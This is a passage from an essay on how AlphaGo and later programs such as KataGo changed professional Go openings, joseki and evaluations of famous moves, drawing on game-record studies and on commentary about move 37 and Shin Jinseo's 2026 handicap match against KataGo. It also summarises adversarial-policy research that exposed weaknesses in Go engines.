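A professional risks nothing by praising a move in a commentary, but may lose prize money and ranking points by playing it at move 6 of a tournament game if it turns out to be bad. His opponent also has every reason to look for a refutation, and will probably share it with his training partners. If the early invasion was a serious mistake, professionals had over two years to punish it before the end of the 2019 count.

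Instead, professionals changed how they answered the invasion. Resigning in sente reports that one of the defender's moves in the old sequence had largely disappeared from high-level openings. Without the omitted exchanges, that move left the defender with only modest influence and gave the invader the next turn. The defender can now keep the corner with a double hane, a second bending move straight after the first, but he lets the invader capture a stone on the outside and play next. Or he can extend quietly, in which case the invader often takes the corner and leaves him with the wall and the next move. These are ordinary trades, which suggests that neither player considers the invasion itself a mistake.

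*Imitating AlphaGo*, a forum commentary on the seventh of the 50 self-play games, notes that after the invasion AlphaGo usually chose a knight's move where humans had usually played a hane. The invasion that became standard included a family of sequences well beyond the one in DeepMind's diagrams.

Professionals' adoption of the invasion is weak evidence that it is better than the moves it replaced. If it reduced a player's chance of winning from 50% to 49%, professionals would need about 39,000 games with it and another 39,000 without it to have a good chance of noticing from results alone. They could all play it for years without finding out that it was slightly worse.

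A move can also become more popular because players copy it. Another of Master's favourites was an enclosure, a pair of stones guarding a corner, with the second stone on the fourth line, two spaces from the first. In *Learning from the Master*, a forum thread from early 2017, Uberdude searched a game database and found that players with a stone on the 3-4 point chose this enclosure as their next move in that corner only 0.5% of the time. A few professionals, such as O Meien, had played it for years, but few others had followed. Within weeks of the Master games, Huang Yunsong and Xie He were playing it in Chinese tournaments.

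The enclosure was as good in December 2016 as it was in January 2017. The only change was that players had seen a much stronger player choose it. John Fairbairn, posting in the same thread, traced the move back 200 years and found several professional games with it shortly before AlphaGo's, so some of the revival may not have been imitation. A graph of the move's popularity would look much the same either way.

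After 2016, professionals' opening moves increasingly matched the programs' choices. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, interprets this as imitation. Imitation doesn't seem to fully explain the early 3-3 invasion, however. Li Zhe gave a reason for playing it that he could not have learned from AlphaGo, and he invaded much earlier than Master had. His opponents and Ke's then tested the idea with their own replies.

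The games from spring 2017 are more informative on this point than the larger numbers from 2019. By 2019, professionals could check the invasion with strong programs at home, so its continued popularity partly reflected the programs' favorable evaluations. In spring 2017, they mostly had to rely on their own analysis and on each other.

### The Magic Sword

AlphaGo's variation of the Magic Sword, a joseki family, reversed a similar judgement. By conventional joseki knowledge, letting Black have the big wall in return for the corner was a bad trade. Uberdude found what appears to be this exchange in two Master games, game 35 against Jiang Weijie and game 41 against Kim Jiseok.

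Kim had therefore lost to the early 3-3 invasion before he won with it. Reviewing game 41 in an online lecture, he regretted his hane at move 17. He would have preferred to cut immediately, making his wall thicker while Master secured the corner. He hadn't expected Master's reply at move 26, a wide knight's move, and thought it was good.

Uberdude asked Kim whether Black should then have played nearer the centre to preserve the wall's influence, as Ryu Minhyung had done against him in the GS Caltex Cup a few months earlier. Kim said maybe, but he wanted to know what Master would play next. That game may well be the tournament win that DeepMind publicised. If so, Kim had already won a tournament game with the variation but still didn't know how good it was against the best reply.

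The two Master games don't settle the question either, because a wall's value depends on how it is used, and Jiang may have used a good one badly. Redmond heavily criticised Jiang for leaving the centre to make an ordinary approach move in a corner, and thought the fast time limit had contributed.

The Magic Sword variation had far fewer chances to spread than the 3-3 invasion. It can arise only after one player chooses a particular approach and the other a particular pincer, whereas the invasion needs only a 4-4 stone. The 2019 list of twenty sequences, the last of which occurred once in 49 games, doesn't include the Magic Sword.

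### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Shoulder hits in general became fashionable after the Master games. Uberdude describes Gu Li playing some early ones in the 2017 Tianyuan, a Chinese title tournament, much as he had in his game with Master. In the next round Gu lost to Zhou Ruiyang, who combined several shoulder hits with Master's large enclosure. Shoulder hits usually aim at the centre, but Gu ended up with a large territory there, while Zhou came out ahead in the trades along the sides.

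Uberdude doesn't mention whether any of these stones were on the fifth line. The 2019 list includes one shoulder hit, played against an enclosure built around a 4-4 stone, which appeared once every 35 games. But the list covers only corner sequences, so a side move like move 37 could not have appeared in it, however popular it was.

There is therefore no good figure for how often professionals played fifth-line shoulder hits after 2016, and no sign that the move ever became common. KataGo's main developer, a strong amateur who has spent years looking at the program's analysis of games, writes in the discussion *what was so great about move 37* that later surprises had a much bigger impact on professional play. This is an informed opinion, not a count, but it fits the difference between the 3-3 invasion and the shoulder hit. Most games have a 4-4 stone to invade, and players can learn the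 main continuations in advance. A fifth-line shoulder hit needs an opposing stone on the fourth line, and in every game the player has to judge whether there is enough support nearby to make up for the territory underneath.

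## What large collections of game records show

The large studies of professional game records measure how much play changed overall after AlphaGo, but they don't track fifth-line shoulder hits. Their findings seem to conflict. The professional Shibano Toramaru wrote in *Fuseki Revolution* (2022) that techniques invented by AI were replacing standard moves (the fuseki is the whole-board opening). Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) found only a "modest, short-lived disruption". Most of the conflict disappears once you account for how much of each game a study covers.

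### The first two moves

Beheim, who studies how cultures change, treated openings as a tradition that players hand down. He used 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, about 31,600 of them from 2016 or later, and left out handicap games and any game in which a program played. He rotated or mirrored every game so that Black's first stone fell in the top right of the board, then sorted the games by their first two moves.

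More than 16,000 different pairs of first moves are possible, not counting turned and mirrored copies. Players had used 256 of them, and eight pairs accounted for 90% of the games. A plain count of 256 openings would therefore exaggerate the variety, so Beheim calculated an effective number instead:

D = exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p,

and p is the share of games that begin with each opening. If players use four openings equally often, D is 4. If one of the four has 70% of the games and the others have 10% each, D is about 2.6. For the whole collection D is about 11, which is the variety you would get from players choosing evenly among 11 openings.

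To measure change from one year to the next, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of the two years' shares) − ½ [H(year 1) + H(year 2)].

It ranges from 0, when every opening has the same share in both years, to 1 (using base-2 logarithms), when the two years have no openings in common. The collection has far more games from recent decades than from earlier ones, so Beheim calculated both measures from random samples of 100 games per period and averaged the results over 100 such samples.

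Opening variety reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo existed, and rose moderately when strong Go programs arrived. Divergence rose sharply in 2018 and then fell back to its earlier level. Moves 3 to 5 show a similar spike and fall. Beheim considers the recent change incremental compared with that of the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically new openings. Nearly all of those openings had vanished by the 1990s.

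The fall in divergence after 2018 is easy to misread. Divergence compares each year only with the year before, so it drops as soon as players settle on something new. In this invented example, a new opening takes over from an old one for good:

| Year | Share of the new opening | Divergence from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 0.007 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.214 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.002 |
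| 5 | 65% | 0 |

By year 4 the divergence is almost zero again, even though players never return to the old opening. So the figures after 2018 show that openings were changing more slowly, but not that professionals had gone back to what they played before AlphaGo.

Beheim has better evidence for continuity. He drew the common openings as branching trees, seven moves deep, and the main families after 2016 were the ones that players had established during the 20th century. He also mapped 6,000 games by their first 50 moves. The distance between two games depends on how many moves you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The games cluster by their first three moves, and no new cluster appeared after AlphaGo.

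Players could change much of their play in one corner, though, without creating a new cluster on such a map. One of Beheim's examples pairs a game from 1916 with one from 2017. Both begin R16, D17, Q3 and differ at move 4. The same run of five moves (C15, C14, C16, D14, E16) later appears in both, at moves 8 to 12 in the older game and 10 to 14 in the newer one. The method rates the two games as relatively similar, despite the different moves around the shared run.

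### Eight moves in a corner

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies corner play, starting from 69,996 professional games played between 2003 and 2021. It records the first eight moves that the players made alternately in the first corner where a fight developed, because fights in the other corners depend more on the stones already on the board.

Until 2016, the four most common sequences together made up about 8 to 13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The most popular sequence of the later period had almost never appeared before the programs, and it soon reached 18.7%. It was probably a 3-3 invasion, since invasions topped the 2019 list of corner sequences.

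Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure whether a few firms dominate a market. The index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares, rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives another kind of effective number. By this measure, professionals went from playing the equivalent of about 200 equally common corner sequences to about 20.

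That is a drastic change, and it can happen without any change in the first two moves. Take two games, one from 2015 and one from 2019, that both begin with Black at Q16 and White at D4, each on a 4-4 point. Suppose the next four moves are also the same, and at move 7 Black turns to White's stone at D4:

| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 and 2 | Q16, D4 | Q16, D4 |
| Moves 3 to 6 | Same in both games | Same in both games |
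| Move 7 | Black F3, approaching from the side | Black C3, invading at the 3-3 point |
| Move 8 | White C6, extending up the left side | White D3, blocking |

These two games count as the same opening in Beheim's main count, and they also match in his check on moves 3 to 5. His divergence would therefore have stayed at zero even if every professional had switched from the first game's moves to the second's. In a count of corner sequences, the games belong to different patterns from the second stone in the corner onwards.

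The two studies differ on whether variety rose or fell. Beheim found slightly more variety in the first two moves after AlphaGo, and Choi and colleagues found much less in the corners. Both can be true, because players may be more willing to vary where they place their first stones but less willing to vary what they do next. Beheim's trees give this explanation some support. The family that begins Q16, D16 branched out greatly between 1992 and 2015, then thinned out again once the programs arrived.

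If the eight moves start with the 4-4 stone, they end at the seventh move of the invasion, before the exchanges that AlphaGo left out. The study can detect the invasion's new popularity, but it would therefore miss AlphaGo's most original contribution to it.

The study has no comparison group, because every professional had heard about AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues rely instead on the shares having been steady for about 15 years before the jump, which makes a slow trend an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify one cause. They date the change from February 2017, when the public could first download Leela, a strong program that preceded Leela Zero. That year professionals could also learn from Master's wins, Ke Jie's games with the early invasion, AlphaGo's self-play games, Leela Zero and AlphaGo Teach, and yearly figures can't separate these influences.

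The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that the best professionals understood the programs' moves better and so could make more use of them. Memorisation may also explain the gap, because top players had more to gain from preparing openings at home, and a memorised sequence adds to the share as much as one the player understands. Professionals also spent less time on these corner sequences than before and more on the later, less predictable parts of the game, which fits both explanations.

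### Where a game becomes new

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that games departed from earlier ones after fewer moves than before. If professionals were all playing the same few corner sequences, their games might be expected to look more alike.

Researchers examined the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in total. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not played in any earlier game in the collection. The game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50. A higher score means an earlier departure.

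The score should fall over time, because each new game adds sequences that later players might repeat. It did fall for decades, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Novel moves also became closer in quality to other moves, at least according to KataGo. Shin and colleagues used the program to compare the win rate after each human move with the win rate after KataGo's own choice. Before strong Go programs appeared, novel moves scored an average of 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Once the programs appeared, the difference fell to 0.09 points.

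The researchers ran several checks to test whether players had simply memorised new moves that a program had shown them. They removed every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and still found a rise in novelty. They also added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the collection, as if they dated from just before AlphaGo. A human move that repeated one of these sequences no longer counted as new, but the result hardly changed.

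These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a good deal of copying. A professional's move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or the first choice of the older program he practised with. And 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, a small sample of what players could have seen at home. Better moves in positions that players can't have memorised are more convincing evidence that they weren't only copying. By move 21, 99% of games had become unique, and the quality of moves also improved between moves 21 and 50.

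A review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, helps to explain how games could become more novel while corner play became less varied. Novelty is how much a game differs from earlier games, and diversity is how much the games in a set differ from one another. If all professionals adopt the same new sequence in the same year, their games can be more novel than the previous year's but less diverse.

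Even if Go players used only 20 sequences in each of the four corners, they could combine them in 160,000 ways, before counting different orders of play. Nearly all of those whole-board positions would be new, though no corner contained anything unusual. An early novel move is therefore weak evidence that a player had a new idea.

Youngblood and colleagues also warn against blaming AI for all the convergence, because Beheim found that it started earlier. The variety of first moves peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players, and declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This plausibly explains the first two moves, but it explains the corners much less well, because their variety barely changed during the internet years and collapsed only around 2017.

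### Agreement with a program

Another way to look for the programs' influence is to count how often professionals choose a program's preferred move. *PGD* uses KataGo to do this for 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021. After 2016, agreement rose steeply in the first 50 moves and much less in later moves. Players can prepare for openings because they are similar from game to game, but by move 100 they are almost always in a position that nobody has studied.

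Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, report the same pattern in 98,525 games. This adds little independent support, because PAGE extends PGD, draws on the same archive and uses the same version of KataGo for its analysis.

KataGo searched only 100 simulated lines for most moves, and 1,000 where the first search showed a large swing, far fewer than DeepMind used for AlphaGo Teach. A short search is good enough to show a trend over tens of thousands of games, but it can't reliably rank two nearly equal moves. If a professional plays the one KataGo ranked lower, that counts as a disagreement, so the figures can't be used to judge whether any particular move was right.

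Players' agreement with programs also began to rise long before there were any programs to copy. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis that used a program similar to AlphaGo Zero to replay 300 years of human games. The program's choices matched the players' moves more and more often over the centuries, and the match improved steeply from 2017. The earlier players were presumably finding better moves by themselves, and some of the later agreement may have come about in the same way, but the sudden steepening suggests that the programs had an influence.

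Even then, a game record doesn't show why a professional played the program's move. He may not believe that it is best. He may have chosen it in advance because he expects his opponent to know the alternatives too well, or because everyone else is playing it and he doesn't want to be caught unprepared.

### Positions left unsettled

After move 50, professionals chose KataGo's moves only a little more often than before. Their games still changed in other ways. In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues published a measure of how much of the board is undecided at once, which they call tension. They calculate it in four steps:

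1. KataGo estimates, for every point on the board, which player will own it at the end.
2. A program divides the board into groups of stones and contested empty areas.
3. It adds a stone on a random empty point and notes how the ownership estimates shift. Two places whose estimates shift in the same trial count as linked, and the link is stronger when they are close together. The program averages this over many random stones.
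4. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It is high when many places depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them.

For each four-year group of about 150 major tournament games from 1980 to 2026, the researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly flat until 2007, climbed from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled well above its pre-2008 level. Modern professionals leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, though slightly less than Leela Zero does. One habit that would have this effect is playing the early 3-3 invasion without its last four moves, which leaves both the corner and the wall a little unsettled.

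Higher tension does not in itself mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily from beginners to experts, because beginners get into messy local fights that they can't resolve. Professionals had to change how they played to raise it again, and they didn't always handle the added tension well. In balanced positions, their error rate keeps rising through the late middle game, while the rate for strong programs stays low.

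The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with the first programs to use the kind of tree search later used in AlphaGo, such as Crazy Stone in about 2006. That explanation is hard to accept, because Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan in 2013, and professionals had little reason to learn strategy from it five years earlier. A change in who was playing seems at least as likely. *PGD* describes a wave of strong young Chinese players who arrived at about that time, and they may have preferred more complicated games.

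The four-year groups are also too wide to date the peak. The 2016–2019 group mixes games from early 2016, when hardly any professional had seen AlphaGo play, with games from 2019, when most had a strong program at home. A straight line fits the whole period fairly well, so the data confirm that tension rose, but not that it jumped in 2016.

With these results, the studies can be put in order of how far into the game they look:

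| Study | Part of the game | Finding after AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Beheim | First two moves, with a check on moves 3 to 5 | A burst of change in 2018, then stability; the same main families of openings |
| Choi and colleagues | First eight moves in a corner | Top four sequences rise from 8–13% to as much as 37% |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | First 60 moves | Games depart from earlier ones sooner |
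| *PGD* | First 50 moves and the rest | Much more agreement with KataGo early on, only a little more later |
| Cerioli and colleagues | First 200 moves | More of the board unresolved, continuing a rise that began in 2008 |

Shibano's "revolution" took place mainly in the corners, in the joseki that professionals had memorized. Players still started their games much as they had since the late 20th century. A historian with four centuries of games can point to a bigger change in the 1930s, but for a professional who has to relearn most of his joseki at 25, the recent change is a revolution.

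### Watching AlphaGo and consulting a program

Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves from March 2016, but they had no comparable program to practise with until October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became available. These programs could show them candidate moves, win rates and likely continuations for any position they entered. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses this delay to compare the two kinds of learning material.

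The study uses a measure called the Human–AI Gap:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move),

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program puts the chance at 52% after its own move and 49% after the human's, the gap is 3 percentage points. If both choose the same move, the gap is zero. The researchers had Leela Zero judge about 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median 1.7, so a minority of bad mistakes accounted for much of the loss.

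The gap barely changed in the year and a half after the Lee Sedol match. It narrowed clearly once players had the programs themselves, mostly in the first 50 moves. Other studies also found better moves from 2017 onwards, and *Computers and chess masters* puts the eventual gain at about two percentage points of win rate.

South Korean men have to do 18 to 24 months of military service, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Professionals who were in the army when the programs came out had little chance to use them and didn't improve. After October 2017, the gap for the other players narrowed by 0.28 points more than it did for the soldiers. Military service itself might have harmed the soldiers' play, so the researchers also looked at men who served in 2015, before AlphaGo. Their gap had not changed significantly compared with that of other players.

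This is the best evidence in these studies that the programs caused a change, because it compares players who had different access to them during the same months. It is less conclusive about AlphaGo's games. For the period when players could only watch, the estimated benefit is 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a harm of about 0.2 points to a benefit of about 0.3, a range that includes the 0.28 found later. Besides losing access to a computer, the soldiers missed months of study with colleagues who were using one.

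Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals improved only once they could see the program's "reasoning process". That description is generous, since players still had to work out the reasons themselves. Unlike AlphaGo's published games, the programs also let players check their own mistakes as often as they liked and get an answer each time. Players would probably have improved from that even if they never understood why the recommended moves were better.

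Li Zhe, Ke Jie and others were playing the early 3-3 invasion in official games in spring 2017, months before Leela Zero came out. This contradicts the researchers' further claim that professionals did not modify their strategy after observing AlphaGo's moves. The gap may not reflect such a change because it measures how much win rate a move loses, not what kind of move it is. If a player replaces an ordinary approach move with an invasion that Leela Zero rates about the same, his gap barely changes, even if his opinion of the invasion has changed a lot.

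A smaller gap doesn't show understanding either. To see whether their measure could detect cheating, the researchers tested it on a 13-year-old professional who admitted in 2020 that she had used a program during an online match. Her average gap was 1.0 points in that match and 2.4 in her other games. The measure detected the cheating, but it also gave her a better score for copied moves than for her own.

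All such scores assume that the program is right, which is reasonable on average. In the same Korean games, the winners' moves had a smaller gap than the losers' (3.4 points against 3.9), so Leela Zero's evaluations are related to who wins. But if the program undervalues a certain kind of move, professionals who stop playing it will score better even if they aren't playing better.

Even a correct win rate may be the wrong yardstick for games between people. *PGD* compares KataGo's estimate of Black's chances with the share of games that Black actually won at each level of komi:

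| Komi | KataGo's estimate for Black | Games Black won |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 64% | 55.5% |
| 5.5 | 56% | 53.2% |
| 6.5 | 48% | 50.4% |
| 7.5 | 39% | 46.9% |
| 8 | 39% | 48.9% |

Raising komi from 5.5 to 7.5 puts Black two points further behind. KataGo's estimate of Black's chance of winning drops by 17 percentage points, while Black's actual win rate drops by about 6. The comparison is rough because the games at different komi come from different years and countries, but it suggests that an opening move that loses two points lowers KataGo's estimate nearly three times as much as it lowered the professionals' actual chances of winning.

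## What stronger programs later said about the disputed moves

An average over a million moves can show that professionals improved, but it can't settle what the commentators in Seoul disagreed about, which was individual moves. By the end of 2019, anyone with a good graphics card could check those moves with KataGo, which was very likely already stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

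### Move 37

AI Sensei published its KataGo review of the second game on 9 December 2019. KataGo, which had learned from its own games, chose the same shoulder hit at P10 that Redmond had taken for a relay error, but it would have made one other exchange (a move and its answer) first. The review gives no win rates, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the exchange hurt AlphaGo's chances.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports that the evaluation changes little at move 37 or over the next two or three moves, and that Lee's reply was fine. He adds that both players had other moves that were about equally good.

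KataGo evaluates a position on the assumption that the player to move will choose well. Its estimate before move 37 therefore reflects Black's best options, and its estimate afterward reflects White's best replies. If White could have punished the move, with the textbook reply at Q10 or any other that KataGo's search found, the estimate would have dropped whether or not Lee played that reply. The estimate barely changed, so KataGo found no way for White to punish move 37.

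A move can still be exceptional when the estimate stays steady. If a position has only one good move and the program's estimate already assumes it, playing that move leaves the estimate unchanged, and every other move lowers it. Wu's remark about the alternatives is therefore the evidence against calling move 37 uniquely brilliant. He doesn't list them, so they may or may not include P7, the move Redmond considered more normal. AlphaGo could have played one of them with about the same chance of winning, so move 37 did not win the game either.

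### From one in ten thousand to one in four

Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, compared with AlphaGo's one in ten thousand. The two figures don't conflict, because AlphaGo's was the chance that a human would play the move, while KataGo's is the chance that KataGo itself would.

AlphaGo's figure estimates how likely a person was to play P10. KataGo's network learned from KataGo's own games to predict the moves that the search ended up favouring, so its 25% is roughly a forecast of how much of the search will go to P10. Both figures could be accurate if people almost never play a fifth-line shoulder hit in such positions and KataGo often does.

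The difference greatly affects how soon the search tries a move. In the earlier worked example, where all moves looked equally good at first, a move at one in ten thousand was first tried at about the ten-thousandth simulated line. A move at 25% would be tried within the first four or so. KataGo starts with P10 as one of its main candidates, while AlphaGo's search had to overcome a prediction that a human would almost never play there.

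Wu concludes that finding the move doesn't require deep calculation, because it leads to no critical fight that a player has to solve and the likely continuations are fairly easy to see. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which he thinks no player or program could work out by brute force.

Wu says the network's initial suggestions are often wrong, and the search then has to filter out the moves that fail tactically, so the 25% does not measure the move's quality. KataGo's evaluation held steady after it searched the position, which is better evidence for move 37.

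### Where the second game turned

Cerioli and colleagues had KataGo evaluate every position of the game, with 500 simulated lines for each. Black's win rate starts at about 40%, because White receives 7.5 points of komi. AlphaGo's win rate jumps the most at move 50, which Lee played, and AlphaGo stays decisively ahead from then on. Its win rate levels off near 100% by move 75.

That contradicts a good deal of what professionals and other observers believed in March 2016, and most of it had nothing to do with move 37:

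| Opinion in 2016 | KataGo's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Kim Myungwan, around move 150: Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko | Lee's most costly move was move 50 |
| The expert commentary Ken Regan consulted: Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37 | AlphaGo was clearly ahead from move 50 |
| Commentators at move 167: AlphaGo had made a blatant mistake and Lee had a chance | AlphaGo's lead survived the move |
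| Yoo Changhyuk: mistakes in the endgame cost Lee the game | AlphaGo was winning long before the endgame |

The third row supports An Younggil's reading of such moves as a declaration of victory. AlphaGo may well have given up points at move 167 without giving up the win.

A search of only 500 lines can easily get a difference of a percentage point or two wrong, but search error is much less likely to explain the biggest swing in a game. "Decisively" may also be too strong, because KataGo's win rates assume play like its own, and Yoo could be right that a human in Lee's position would still have had chances against another human.

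KataGo can't test Regan's suggestion that move 37 hurt Lee psychologically. The timing fits, since Lee's big loss came only 13 moves later, after he had spent a large part of his remaining time on his reply. But players also make large mistakes in the early middle game without any such shock. In the 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals that Cerioli and colleagues analysed, the largest swing usually came well before the most complicated stage of the game.

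Wu notes that in many of the 60 games AlphaGo played online as Master, the programs' evaluations already put the human far behind by the end of the opening. He doubts that today's professionals would fall behind so early.

### The peep, D14 and the fight in the lower left

Redmond returned to the second game in *AlphaGo to Zero*, a review that he and Chris Garlock first broadcast on 17 May 2020. He went over several moves that are much less famous than move 37. Viewers who had followed the match live recalled what other professionals had thought of these moves.

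The most interesting case is a fight in the lower left. Lee cut off AlphaGo's group around D5 by playing at E5, and secured his own stones along the bottom. One viewer recalls that Takao Shinji, a Japanese professional commentating at the time, considered this clearly good for Lee and found it hard to see what AlphaGo was trying to do. The viewer agreed at the time, thinking AlphaGo had taken on a heavy group, one that is a burden to defend, in exchange for almost nothing.

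Redmond argued that Black could squeeze White from the centre. If so, the cut-off group was a source of strength, and AlphaGo had gained something in return for its stones. The viewer called this the most convincing verbal explanation he had come across. It is also more useful than a win rate, because another strong player can set up the position, try the squeeze and see how much it gains.

According to the same viewer, Lee's first regret when he reviewed the game was cutting at E5 instead of playing at F4. This may be the mistake that KataGo found at move 50, but Cerioli and colleagues give only the move's number, and the viewer gives only its location. If they mean the same move, then while the audience kept talking about the shoulder hit, Lee identified the turning point within hours and without a program's help.

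AlphaGo's move at D14 drew a more careful reaction. One viewer remembers Kim Myungwan remarking that if AlphaGo knew this move was working, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. Another remembers the commentator on the same channel saying that if D14 was a good move, the program was stronger than he was. These are probably two memories of one remark. In both versions, Kim said what the move would mean about AlphaGo if it was good, without claiming to know whether it was.

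The old rule against an early peep like move 15 may have depended on a sequence that nobody thought to change. Players had generally disliked the peep because it removes other possibilities on that side. A viewer suggested that earlier masters had only considered it after Black's usual extension along the bottom, when Black's group was already strong and the peep added little. AlphaGo left out the extension, which by this account made the peep more useful. Professionals had made the same kind of mistake about the early 3-3 invasion, which they judged by a sequence the invader didn't have to finish. The explanation for the peep is only a viewer's guess, but anyone with KataGo could test it by comparing the peep with and without the extension.

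Professionals could also reach a firmer opinion of a disputed exchange without the help of a later program. Fan recalls that Nie Weiping brought up the opening of the fifth game at a dinner. Nie used tewari, removing four white stones and four corresponding black ones, and concluded that AlphaGo had been right to consider the result good for White.

### What its defenders can still claim

Someone can accept everything KataGo shows about move 37 and still think the move deserves its fame, because a move can be new and instructive even if other moves are at least as good.

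The novelty of P10 is hard to dispute. Takemiya played his higher reducing moves in games where he was building a huge centre, and AlphaGo's own network estimated that a human had almost no chance of playing P10. The move was still surprising in 2016, even though KataGo now plays such moves routinely.

Wu doesn't think move 37 affected the result, but he still considers it a reasonable example of what made AlphaGo different. He says people tended to picture game programs as calculating machines guided by human-written rules, because successful chess programs had worked that way. There was little to calculate at move 37. The choice depended on judging the whole board, which professionals had regarded as their own strength, and they could see at once that AlphaGo's judgement differed from theirs.

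That is a good reason to remember Move 37, but people learned more from it about programs than about Go. The early 3-3 invasion changed how professionals play in most of their games, and the squeeze in the lower left may have mattered more to the result than Move 37 did. Move 37 is easy to explain to someone who doesn't play, because the stone was one line higher than teachers allowed.

### Where programs go wrong

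All of this relies on KataGo as a judge, and KataGo makes mistakes. Some of them are very large.

The best-known failures come from research by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023). *Adversarial policies in Go* describes games in which a program that had learned to beat KataGo did so despite playing poorly by normal standards. It led KataGo to form a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, and Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to tell whether they are safe. In one game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1% between one turn and its next. The researchers note that in another game, a person who had played for only a few months might have seen how to save the group.

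In some positions, KataGo failed to find the right move even after simulating a billion lines. A human could exploit the weakness too. Choi Seung-woo reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that a leading American amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in February 2023.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds in which an attacking program searched for new weaknesses and the defender trained against them. Each defended program could still lose to an attack that used some version of the looping-group problem.

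By 2026 the trick had become less effective, at least when humans tried it. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, said that its obvious forms no longer work on KataGo. He expects that many other weaknesses exist but are harder for people to recognise. His view is compatible with the 2024 results, because a program that can play millions of games to find a weakness is a much tougher test than a person trying a known trick.

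Deep tactical problems are another weak point. Wu reports on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that modern programs all failed in some way on one famous, extremely deep Go problem. He trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors. Programs can also make mistakes in positions simple enough for another program to solve exactly. *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), a thesis from the University of Alberta, matched KataGo against a perfect solver in a set of endgame positions, and KataGo succeeded 90.8% of the time.

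Professionals also notice smaller errors. Morse says that when Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, comments on his own championship games, he sometimes points out a KataGo recommendation that he believes is wrong. A professional who has studied with the program for years may be right to reject one of its recommendations.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap, seems at first to cast more doubt on the judge.

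Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, or about 18.5 by Morse's estimate. The same report says Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and the time advantage to give both sides roughly equal chances.

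KataGo also played a strange move in the first game. Its first stone (move 3, counting Shin's two handicap stones) approached a corner from unusually far away and high up. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him instead of playing the best ones. Shin defended too much, found that he had fallen behind, then started a fight in the centre and lost. Morse found the move hard to explain too, because KataGo would almost never play it without the special setting for handicap games, which the organisers had apparently turned down.

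The parallel with move 37 is fairly close. A strange move from a program can unsettle an opponent whether or not the move is good, even when the opponent has studied that program for years. Lee knew much less about AlphaGo when he came back from his smoking break and saw move 37.

In the second game Shin chose the "Flying Knife", one of the 3-3 invasions that became popular after AlphaGo. It is long and complicated and fills much of the board, leaving the stronger player less room to catch up. Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to it. KataGo's search cannot account for an opponent who knows the answers in advance, so it treated the sequence as a difficult fight that a weaker player would get wrong. Shin later survived a real fight in the middle game, though at one point he thought he would lose, and won by 4.5 points.

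Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, so by Morse's figures he lost only about 7 points of his starting advantage. Morse describes much of that loss as deliberate. Shin gave up small amounts to keep the position simple, much as AlphaGo had with the slack moves that confused commentators in 2016.

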